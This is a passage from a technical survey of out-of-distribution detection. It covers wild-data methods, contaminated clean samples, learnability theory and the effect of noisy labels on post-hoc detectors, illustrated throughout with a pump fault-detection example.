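Their proof gives little assurance when π, the share of unfamiliar inputs, is realistic. The limit on familiar images wrongly removed includes the term π/(1 − π), and the limit on unfamiliar images missed includes (1 − π)/(2π). If π is 10%, the second term is 450%, so that limit doesn't rule out any error rate. Both terms are below 100% only when π is between a third and a half. In the main tests on CIFAR-100, with π at one half, Medix had an FPR95 of 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for WOODS. Abbas and colleagues left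 SAL out of that comparison, but Geng and colleagues measured its FPR95 at 1.4% with the same π.

These results don't cover very rare faults. Neither Katz-Samuels and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested data with less than 5% unfamiliar inputs, and faults may make up 2% or less of the pump's data.

### When deployment brings something else

In most of these tests, the unfamiliar images in the wild data and in the test came from the same collection. The theory depends on this too. Blanchard and colleagues describe their detectors as optimal "regardless of the distribution on novelties", but they mean the novelties in the mixed sample. Suppose a cracked impeller gives a reading of −5, and no pump cracked an impeller during the 10,000 hours. Then p_out is practically zero at −5, and the ratio there is 0.98, the same as for a healthy reading, even though a simple three-sigma rule would have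 flagged it. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a hybrid method that falls back on looking for low density when the mixed sample contains no novelties.

Both WOODS and SAL got much worse when the unfamiliar images in the wild data differed from those used for testing. Random web images made up 10% of the wild data, while the unfamiliar test images came from the usual five collections. The table shows average FPR95. Its last column gives the result for the best of the detectors in Du and colleagues' comparison that used no wild data.

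| Method and familiar data | Same unfamiliar images | Different unfamiliar images | Best without wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS, CIFAR-100 | 11.5% | 54.3% | 42.8% |
| SAL, CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 7.5% | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-100, WOODS with the wrong wild data did worse than a good detector that used no wild data, though it still beat the plain energy score, which missed 72.1% of unfamiliar inputs. SAL kept a small advantage on the easier CIFAR-10. But in another CIFAR-100 test, SAL missed 43% of shrunken TinyImageNet pictures when the wild data contained cropped ones.

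Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested WOODS on a practical task, identifying diseases from photographs of apple leaves. The wild data combined 1,505 leaf photographs with 1,600 miscellaneous images, and the unfamiliar test images showed cars, textures and flowers. WOODS missed 86% of the cars, 60% of the textures and 85% of the flowers. Energy-based training on the same 1,600 images, all labelled as unfamiliar, missed 31% of the cars, 23% of the textures and 21% of the flowers. Without extra data, the energy score missed at least 95% of each.

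The wild data therefore helped, but far less than knowing which images were unfamiliar. Some of the gap may come from the optimisation, because Shah also found that constrained training could be unstable on a dataset of this size.

Familiar inputs can change as well. Suppose that after the overhaul, the factory fits the sensor that reads two degrees high. Its readings appear only in the mixed sample, so the comparison counts them as signs of a fault, and the detector learns to flag a healthy pump. SCONE, an extension of WOODS, is designed to prevent this by adding a margin to the energy score, so that familiar inputs that look different are still classified as familiar.

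But Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, found that SCONE's performance dropped sharply when the data moved to a new setting. They added a penalty for sudden changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. This improved detection on images that changed gradually, but made little difference when successive collections were unrelated. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) makes the broader criticism that methods built for a fixed setting don't address how a detector should change as the setting changes.

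### When the clean sample isn't clean

All of these methods need a sample that the engineer knows to be familiar. Blanchard and colleagues assume that this sample comes only from the familiar distribution, and Du and colleagues assume the same of their labelled data. The main experiments on WOODS, SAL, LoD and Medix all use standard image collections as this sample and add no contamination, so they don't show what happens when the sample is contaminated.

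The formula for the ratio gives part of the answer. Suppose a share e of the "clean" sample is contaminated with the same faults as the mixed one, and write r for p_out(x)/p_in(x). The ratio that the classifier learns becomes

[(1 − π) + πr] / [(1 − e) + er]

This ratio still rises with r if π is greater than e, so the ranking stays correct as long as the clean sample is cleaner than the mixed one. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and cannot rank the hours. If the "clean" sample is the dirtier one, the order reverses and faulty hours look the most normal.

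Even when the order is right, the signal can be much weaker. With 2% worn-bearing hours in the mixed sample and 1% in the clean one, the ratio at a reading of 6 falls from 2.6 million to about 2. A classifier with limited data could easily miss a difference that small in a rare group of records. If a fault appears in the clean sample but not in the mixed one, its ratio is close to zero, so the detector scores it as more normal than healthy running.

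SAL would probably fail in a similar way. A classifier trained to label worn-pump hours "normal load" does so with high confidence, and confident predictions have small gradients. Later worn-pump hours therefore get low scores, and the filter leaves them out of the candidate outliers. The second network also trains on the mislabelled hours as examples of what to accept.

The engineer should therefore choose a purer clean sample, even if it is smaller. A few hundred hours of data from just after an overhaul may be more useful than several months in which the pump only seemed healthy, because those months could contain as much wear as the data the engineer wants to compare them with.

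## The view that detectors cannot be trusted even with clean data

Some researchers doubt that detectors trained on clean data are good enough to serve as the standard to match, as they do in most of the work described so far. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that reweights the pool) argue that detectors based on a trained classifier measure the wrong quantity. Theorists have also proved that a sample of familiar inputs, however large and clean, often contains too little information to build a reliable detector.

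The operator wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The Mahalanobis score instead measures distance between features, and the maximum softmax probability measures how sure the classifier is of its choice among familiar classes.

Suppose the pump's classifier can tell its four states apart using only temperature and power draw. Training then doesn't require its features to include the vibration reading. If a cracked impeller shakes the pump without changing the other two readings, the features look like those of a healthy hour and the classifier's confidence is high, so both scores miss the fault. A healthy hour on the border between normal and heavy load lowers the classifier's confidence and may cause a false alarm. Both errors can occur when the classifier does its own job perfectly, so cleaner training records wouldn't help.

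### Where the errors come from

Li and colleagues tested the argument on photographs, using two networks that had not needed to learn what a dog looks like. The first, a small network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The second network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

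Networks that learn more classes keep more information, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each one they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, with labels that a real detector never has. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups. They attribute the remaining error to *indistinguishable features* and call it irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate some of the overlap.

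The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from *irrelevant features*. Suppose a new fault shifts one feature by four standard deviations, and the threshold accepts 95% of healthy hours. A detector that measures distance in that feature alone catches 98% of the faulty hours. If the distance also includes 99 independent features that the fault doesn't affect, their random variation makes the shift harder to detect, and the detector catches only about 29%.

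To measure this effect, the researchers used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the main directions in which the features varied, and kept the number of directions that gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for two of the four networks. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others. The pump's engineer would have to know what the next fault looks like to choose the right features.

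Scores that measure the classifier's uncertainty also produce errors. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. The scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, which are unfamiliar, the classifier was so confident that the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

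One of their tests on text is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had uncertainty scores with an FPR95 of about 95% on sentence pairs from a different dataset, no better than guessing. But the task was the same in both datasets and the new sentences simply came from image captions, so a user might prefer the model to answer for those pairs.

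### Remedies that help less than they seem to

Larger networks improve detection. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, the softmax score's FPR95 fell from 83% for the smallest network Li and colleagues tested to 56% for the largest, which was trained on internet-scale data. But the oracle's error on the largest network was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse.

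Some researchers instead train several networks and measure how much they disagree, which reflects doubt about which network is right. This doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulates and would disappear with unlimited data. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so this doubt can't be what the operator wants to measure. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

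*Outlier exposure* trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of known outliers. It improved detection of most new kinds of image, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects photographed or processed in a different way. The pump's classifier would likewise lose accuracy whenever a replacement sensor read two degrees high.

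Adding a class for "anything else" gives the classifier a more suitable task, but how well this works depends heavily on the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

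The methods that use wild data come closest to what Li and colleagues recommend, which is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), which these methods estimate by comparing clean and mixed samples. But like the extra class, they depend on having the right examples.

### Modelling the inputs directly

A density model of all three pump sensors would keep the vibration reading, which the classifier discards, so it could catch the cracked impeller. Li and colleagues object that such a model still measures only p_in(x), not the ratio.

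In one example, familiar readings follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1). A perfect model of the familiar readings ranks all readings by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. But the likelihood ratio of unfamiliar to familiar increases with the reading, so the best ranking scores higher readings as more likely to be unfamiliar, which gives 92.1%. A model that wrongly places the familiar readings far below 0 produces this better ranking, even though it fits the data very badly.

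This objection is weaker than it looks because the bad model works only if the faults happen to push the reading in the right direction. If the faults follow N(−2, 1) instead, its AUROC falls to 7.9%, while the accurate model still scores 85.5%. An engineer who doesn't know which way faults will push the reading should prefer the accurate model. No ranking can score above 85.5% against both faults.

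*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more basic problem. Density depends on the units and coordinates of the data. Suppose the engineer replaces each reading with its percentile among healthy readings. A reading of 0 becomes 0.5 and a reading of 3.5 becomes about 0.9998. The engineer can convert each percentile back to a reading, so no information is lost. But the healthy percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere and no reading looks unlikely. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density, even with a perfect model. The ratio p_out/p_in doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

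An engineer with three sensors can choose sensible units and check them, but this is much harder with images. By 2019, several studies had found that generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images, couldn't reliably separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones by likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed instead checking whether an input resembles a typical sample from the model. A standard bell curve in 10,000 dimensions is densest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 100 units away, so a point at the centre is atypical.

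Li and colleagues reply that this depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. A point at the centre looks atypical when measured by its distance from the centre, but typical when measured by the average of its coordinates. They also found that a modern image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures, and could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on.

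*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) detects unfamiliar images using a model that converts images into random noise by a fixed, reversible process. Familiar images should produce noise with the expected distribution, and the detector tests whether a new image does. This test uses more information than the likelihood alone, but the designer still has to decide which departures from that distribution count as signs of an unfamiliar image.

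### What familiar data cannot reveal

No rule can have zero error when the distributions overlap. If healthy readings follow N(0, 1) and faulty ones follow N(2, 1), a reading of 1 is equally likely under either. Even an engineer who knew both distributions exactly would misjudge some readings. If half of all hours were faulty, the best threshold would be 1, and the detector would flag 16% of healthy hours and miss 16% of faulty ones. Raising the threshold to 1.64 would let the detector accept 95% of healthy hours, but it would then miss 36% of faulty ones.

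Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore set a more modest goal than zero error. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, can perform as close as desired to the best rule available to it, given enough of that data. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

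They prove that this is impossible if every pair of distributions is allowed, for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. In the example, the best threshold is 1 if half of all hours are faulty, but about 2.95 if only 2% are. The healthy training data is identical in both cases, so the algorithm has to choose the same threshold and will be wrong in at least one, however many healthy hours it trains on. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which depends on where the faults are but not on their share, as with the faults at 2 and −2.

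If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known not to overlap, but nothing else is known about them, an ordinary neural network can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This is true even though such networks have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way), a limit on their flexibility that makes learning possible in standard classification.

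Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are too many possible photographs for this to be useful. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible photographs. The proof also requires a network large enough to represent almost any way of dividing these photographs into familiar and unfamiliar.

The positive results depend on narrower assumptions. For a fixed familiar distribution, detection is learnable if a single rule performs close to the best possible on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. This can hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

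### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the goal again in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if the engineer can calculate in advance how many familiar examples are enough for a given error rate. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if an algorithm will eventually collect enough examples and stop, but nobody can predict how many it will need.

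| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, at a known rate | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
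| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it doesn't limit the flexibility of the detector. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an average error below 9% for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, and simply accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

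The second row comes with a simple algorithm. Suppose every faulty hour differs from every healthy one by more than 1 unit. The detector accepts a new hour if it lies within 1 unit of any healthy record, and flags it otherwise. It never misses a fault, and its false alarms become rarer as the pool grows. With one sensor whose healthy readings lie between −3 and 3, about 220 records are enough to keep the average false-alarm rate below roughly 1%, whatever the distribution of the readings. With three such sensors, the same calculation gives about 49,000 records. For photographs, the number would be impractically large unless the detector first reduced each one to a few features, which again risks discarding the wrong information.

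The engineer also can't confirm the gap from healthy data. For a bearing that wears out gradually, there is probably no gap, because the readings from the last healthy hour and the first worn hour are almost identical. A gap is more plausible for a fault that changes the readings suddenly, such as a broken shaft.

Conformal p-values avoid these impossibility results because they limit only false alarms, which don't depend on the unfamiliar distribution.

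### Whether average performance is enough

The theorems require a detector to work for every unfamiliar distribution in a very large set, but a factory needs one that works for the faults its pumps develop. A detector that catches 80% of those faults is valuable even if somebody can construct a fault it would always miss. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has helpful structure and because benchmarks test average cases rather than worst cases.

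Average performance varies widely between collections of unfamiliar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on a highly accurate ImageNet classifier and reported the best one for each collection. On eleven older collections, the best FPR95 ranged from 1.2%, for photographs of plants, to 48.2%. On NINCO, a newer, hand-checked collection, it was 16.9%.

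The researchers then built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 photographs in its validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray". On these photographs the best FPR95 was 65.0%, so an engineer who had tested only on plants would have been badly misled about the detector. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes its own detector, also acknowledges that it is uncertain how far results on particular datasets indicate a general ability, because most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested.

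Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, which compare images with text. Given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best of these models accepted only 6.0% of the 655 photographs. It accepted 51.3% when a language model guessed which unfamiliar objects might appear. The image features contained most of the necessary information, but using it well required knowing which unfamiliar objects to look for. This supports the argument about irrelevant features.

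Corrupted training data may instead account for part of the 65.0%. ImageNet's training photographs probably contain the same kinds of mistake as its validation photographs, so the classifier may have learned that some barbs are electric rays. If so, correcting the training data would reduce the number of misses.

### What cleaning leaves behind

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) separates the two sources of error more clearly. A document benchmark counted memos as unfamiliar, but both the classifier and the detector had mistakenly been trained on them. The detector, which measures how the classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 32.6%. It ranked memos as more familiar than the documents it was supposed to accept. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the detector's AUROC rose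 to 91.1%, and the Mahalanobis score's rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

Cleaning therefore helped a lot, but the detectors still did worse than a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups, which reached 98.5% on the memos. On three other types of document, with clean training data, the best detector scored between 86% and 91%, while the classifier with labels scored between 96% and 99%. In a separate test on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector scored between 51% and 60%, while the classifier with labels reached 88%.

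The positive theorems assume that every training record is familiar, so cleaning the data is still important. If the algorithm accepts anything within 1 unit of a training record, a single worn-pump hour in the pool makes the detector accept every fault within 1 unit of that hour, and the guarantee against misses no longer holds.

An engineer with enough confirmed faults can find out which problem is worse by building an oracle like the one Li and colleagues used. If a classifier trained on labels can't separate the confirmed faults from healthy hours using the detector's features, cleaning the pool won't fix that, and the engineer needs different features or another sensor. If the classifier can separate them but the detector can't, the cause could be irrelevant features, contamination or both. Retraining the detector on a small set of carefully checked hours would help tell these apart,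 though only for the faults already on record.

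## How much harm wrong labels do

Suppose the pump's normal pool contains no faulty hours, but the technicians have mixed up some of the four states, so many hours of heavy load carry the label "clogged filter". Researchers have developed many ways to train an accurate classifier on labels like these. Experiments so far suggest that these methods often don't restore the performance of a post-hoc detector, even though it takes its score from the classifier, and that some make detection much worse.

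### Twenty detectors on noisy labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the first broad study of post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with noisy labels. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels. Four sets were clean, six contained real mistakes by people or web scrapers, and twelve contained artificial mistakes at the same rates as the real ones. They used three random starts and two stopping points for each pairing of network and label set, which produced 396 classifiers. They then applied 20 detectors to every classifier and tested them on seven collections of unfamiliar images.

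With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and classifiers fell by over 5%. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on clean labels and on real label noise. Clothing1M contains photographs from shopping websites, and the GRAM detector checks how features at several depths of the network vary together.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean, 9% wrong, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100: clean, 40% wrong | Clothing1M: clean, 38% wrong |
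|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3%, 85.2%, 82.5% | 79.9%, 70.9% | 77.6%, 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3%, 84.9%, 83.0% | 81.4%, 73.7% | 85.2%, 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1%, 87.9%, 86.7% | 80.1%, 75.0% | 87.1%, 91.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6%, 90.1%, 86.3% | 83.3%, 75.7% | 85.3%, 85.5% |
| GRAM | 94.5%, 89.5%, 88.6% | 82.9%, 76.3% | 91.0%, 89.1% |

These figures are best cases, because each comes from whichever of 18 classifiers gave that detector its highest score. An engineer with no examples of unfamiliar inputs couldn't choose a classifier this way.

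The last three detectors, which compare an image's features with those of familiar images, did best on noisy labels, though their performance didn't always drop the least. At 9% noise, the Mahalanobis score lost about eight points and the maximum softmax probability lost about six, but the Mahalanobis score had started higher. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that feature-based distances depend less on the classifier's prediction and more on what familiar images look like. The advantage also depends on the network. GRAM and a version of the Mahalanobis score that uses every layer worked well on one kind of network but often did worse than guessing on the other two.

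The Mahalanobis score needs labels to compute its class means, so the researchers tried computing them from a small set with clean labels instead. This made the results worse, even when over 30% of the training labels were wrong. A simple case shows why wrong labels may do little damage here. Suppose the pump's four states are equally common, 30% of labels are wrong, and the mistakes fall evenly on the other three states. If μ_c is the true mean of a state and μ the average of all four means, the mean computed from the noisy labels is

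0.7 μ_c + 0.1 × (sum of the other three means) = 0.6 μ_c + 0.4 μ

All four means move 40% of the way towards their common average, but their arrangement stays the same. A small clean set avoids this shift but gives noisier estimates.

### Why mistakes look like new inputs

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured how well each detector separated unfamiliar images from two groups of familiar ones: those that the classifier labelled correctly and those that it got wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two results:

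AUROC = a × AUROC_right + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

For the maximum softmax probability, the median AUROC_wrong was about 50% regardless of the classifier's accuracy, so the score separated the classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar images no better than chance. The overall AUROC therefore falls as the classifier makes more mistakes, even if AUROC_right stays the same. If AUROC_right is 95%, the overall AUROC is about 93% at 95% accuracy, 86% at 80% accuracy, and 77% at 60% accuracy.

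The formula suggests that a more accurate classifier helps detection partly by making fewer mistakes, while the detector still can't distinguish a mistake from an unfamiliar input. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median AUROC_wrong of at least 60%, and all four use distances or other statistics of the features. Earlier researchers had also found that more accurate classifiers support better detectors, but some concluded that improving the classifier was enough.

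In their supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that twelve detectors were consistently better at catching the classifier's mistakes than at catching unfamiliar images, and that the gap widened when the labels were noisy. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also finds that performance depends on the task. Scores based on class probabilities were best at catching mistakes, while on convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry were best at catching images very different from the familiar ones.

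Flagging a mistake is useful because a technician can correct it. But the number of alarms is limited, so flagged mistakes leave fewer alarms for new faults. Suppose the pump's classifier is 96% accurate, its mistakes all score as more unfamiliar than its correct answers, and new faults score just like its mistakes. A threshold that accepts 95% of healthy hours then flags all of the mistakes and catches every new fault. If wrong labels reduce accuracy to 80%, the same threshold can flag only a quarter of the mistakes, so it catches only a quarter of the new faults. AUROC falls from 98% to 90%, which looks tolerable, but FPR95 rises from 0% to 75%.

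### Why the kind of mistake matters

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can produce equally accurate classifiers but detectors that perform differently. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests, most detectors performed best when the wrong labels were real mistakes and worst when they were artificial errors spread evenly over all images.

Wrong labels do much of this harm by lowering the classifier's confidence on familiar inputs. The standard training loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. If 30% of the pump's labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting classifier gives the correct state a probability of 0.7 in every hour, even the most typical. A new fault might get 0.5, which would stand out if familiar hours got nearly 1, as they would with clean labels, but much less if they got about 0.7. Real mistakes tend to be concentrated in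 certain states. If technicians confuse only heavy load with a clogged filter, the classifier can still be almost certain about idling and normal load.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend evenly spread artificial noise as a worst-case test, but it isn't always the worst case. On Clothing1M, the best result for the maximum softmax probability was 66.0% with real mistakes and 73.9% with evenly spread ones.

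A large network can also memorise the wrong labels if it trains long enough. Stopping training early helped almost every detector, but the researchers used clean labels to choose when to stop, and a factory might not have them.

Pre-training doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, networks pre-trained on ImageNet learned half the species in a bird dataset, or half the models in an aircraft dataset. The detectors then had to recognise the other half as unfamiliar. Wrong labels pushed AUROC towards 50%, and so did unfamiliar classes that were more like the familiar ones.

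### Accurate learners with poor detectors

All of these classifiers used standard training, so the study did not test whether a method designed for noisy labels would also protect the detector. Mao, Zhou and colleagues tested seven such methods, called noise-robust learners, in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026). One of them, DivideMix, treats examples that the network fits easily as correctly labelled, because networks usually fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. It treats the rest as unlabelled and uses the network to predict their classes.

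Mao and colleagues trained each learner, froze the network and used energy to score images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the similar-looking unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, and the very different ones from five other collections, including house numbers and textures. The table shows results when half of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. It leaves out the seventh learner, L2B, which reached only 58.4% accuracy.

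| Learner | Accuracy | AUROC, similar-looking images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |

On similar-looking images, AUROC ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%, but almost all of that range is due to RRL, since the other five learners were within two points of each other. The results on very different images are stronger evidence that an accurate learner can still be worse at detection, because the scores are spread more evenly across learners. ProMix was the most accurate learner, but its detector scored 12 points lower than UNICON's.

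RRL failed even more clearly on CIFAR-10. With half the labels wrong, it still classified 93.9% of familiar images correctly, but its AUROC on very different images was 51.1%. With 80% wrong, its accuracy was 83.4% and its AUROC 30.8%, so it usually ranked house numbers and textures as more familiar than the photographs it had learned to classify.

### Uncertainty collapse

Mao and colleagues call the cause *uncertainty collapse*, meaning that familiar images the classifier gets wrong with low confidence receive scores in the same range as unfamiliar images. They suggest that conflicting labels on similar images make the network rely less on the features that distinguish the classes. The affected images then move towards the boundaries between classes, where unfamiliar images also tend to lie.

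Suppose 40% of the pump's heavy-load hours are mislabeled "clogged filter". The network may learn to ignore whatever distinguishes the two states and give a heavy-load hour a probability of 0.6 for heavy load and 0.4 for clogged filter. A new fault that resembles both states could get the same probabilities, so no confidence threshold would separate it from a heavy-load hour.

In one comparison, the AUROC for separating DivideMix's mistakes from unfamiliar images was about 71% after training on clean labels but 50%, which is chance level, after training on noisy ones, even though the model made fewer mistakes with noisy labels. Label noise therefore changed the mistakes' scores as well as their number.

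This probably explains only part of the damage, however. When RRL was 93.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, it misclassified only 6.1% of the familiar images. Its overall AUROC was 51.1%, so AUROC_right was at most 54%, even if AUROC_wrong were 0%. The detector could therefore barely distinguish unfamiliar images from those the classifier got *right*.

Mao and colleagues' breakdown of another CIFAR-10 test with 50% noise supports the same conclusion. Low-confidence mistakes made up 5.7% of the familiar images and had an AUROC of about 50% against unfamiliar ones. Correct answers with below-median confidence made up 44.3% and had an AUROC of about 70%. Compared with a perfect detector, the mistakes lowered overall AUROC by about 3 points and the low-confidence correct answers lowered it by about 13. Mistakes matter more on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes more of them.

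### Real mistakes and repeated tests

The results on real label noise were mixed. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs, RRL had the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (97.7%), although its detector had failed on CIFAR-10. Across the seven learners, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC on Food-101N was 0.75, where 1 would mean the learners ranked in the same order on both measures.

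On Animal-10N, which has pictures of easily confused pairs of species, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.04. UNICON was the best at detection, with an AUROC of 87.2%, but had the second-lowest accuracy, 71.7%. Only about 8% of the labels in Animal-10N are wrong, so the most accurate learners may not be the best detectors even when there are few wrong labels. With only seven learners, though, neither correlation is precise.

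Mao and colleagues ran most of their tests only once and warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) provides a rough check because it reports results for six of the same learners on very different images. Of 24 comparable AUROC figures, 22 agree to within about four points, and the largest gap is 10.7. RRL's failures on CIFAR-10 appear in both papers. The check isn't independent, because the papers share authors and may share some trained networks.

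Some of the numbers in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* also look wrong. Five of its six learners each have the same AUROC, to one decimal place, for two different sets of human labels on CIFAR-10, so at least one of those columns was probably copied by mistake.

More independent evidence comes from *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025), which used different networks and a nearest-neighbour score. It tested Co-teaching, in which two networks choose easy examples for each other. On the version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators mislabelled 40% of the images, Co-teaching had the highest accuracy of all the methods (86.3%) but an AUROC of only 60.7%. Standard training had a lower accuracy (80.8%) but a much higher AUROC (92.9%).

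Co-teaching did about as badly with clean labels, with an AUROC of around 60%, so the learner itself seems to have damaged detection. This makes the poor results of other learners harder to interpret, because most of those for RRL and ProMix have no clean-label result to compare them with.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but different training methods. Even without added label noise, a network's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well unfamiliar inputs could be detected, and many detectors worked well only with the standard training method.

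### Repairing the detector

Mao and colleagues tried to reverse the collapse with *virtual margin regularisation*. The host learner, the method already handling the noisy labels, first selects examples whose labels it rates as reliable. The regularisation then generates artificial features near the boundaries between classes, or where reliable examples are rare, and treats them as unfamiliar. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes the energies of the real and artificial examples apart. For the pump, an artificial example might lie halfway between heavy load and a clogged filter.

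They tested the repair mainly with PSSCL on CIFAR-10. On very different images with artificial label noise, AUROC rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points, and accuracy rose slightly. At 50% noise, for example, AUROC rose from 92.3% to 95.9%. On human labels, the reported gains reached 13.6 points, but that figure depends on one of the doubtful columns.

PSSCL already had one of the better detectors on CIFAR-10, so these results don't show whether the repair would fix a weaker one like RRL's. Mao and colleagues also found that the repair helped less consistently with unfamiliar images that looked like the training images. This matters for the pump because a new fault may look much like a clogged filter.

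Al Azad and Ibrahim's method, NOODLE, corrects the training loss and also tidies the features. To correct the loss, it estimates a table of probabilities t_jk, the chance that an example of true class j carries the label k. If f_j(x) is the network's probability for the true class j, its predicted probability for the *recorded* label k is

Σ_j f_j(x) t_jk

Training compares this prediction with the recorded labels. If 40% of heavy-load hours are labeled "clogged filter", the network can now assign heavy load a probability of 100% and still correctly predict the labels as 60% "heavy load" and 40% "clogged filter". The technicians' labeling errors no longer have to lower its confidence about the pump's state.

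NOODLE's other part relies on the idea that features for K classes should need only about K main directions. For each batch, it finds the K directions that capture most of the variation and splits each example's features h_i into a part along those directions and a remainder r_i. The full loss is

corrected classification loss + λ Σ_i ‖r_i‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the features are two numbers and the method keeps one direction, (0.6, 0.8). An hour with features (5, 5) splits into (4.2, 5.6) along that direction and a remainder of (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. As in MAW, leaving the lengths unsquared stops a few odd examples from dominating the training.

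With evenly spread noise on half of the CIFAR-10 labels, a nearest-neighbour detector without protection had an average FPR95 of 49.7%. Loss correction, an existing technique for coping with wrong labels, reduced it to 31.4%, and NOODLE reduced it further to 27.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from loss correction. Noise-robust training can help detection, even though some accurate noise-robust learners had poor detectors.

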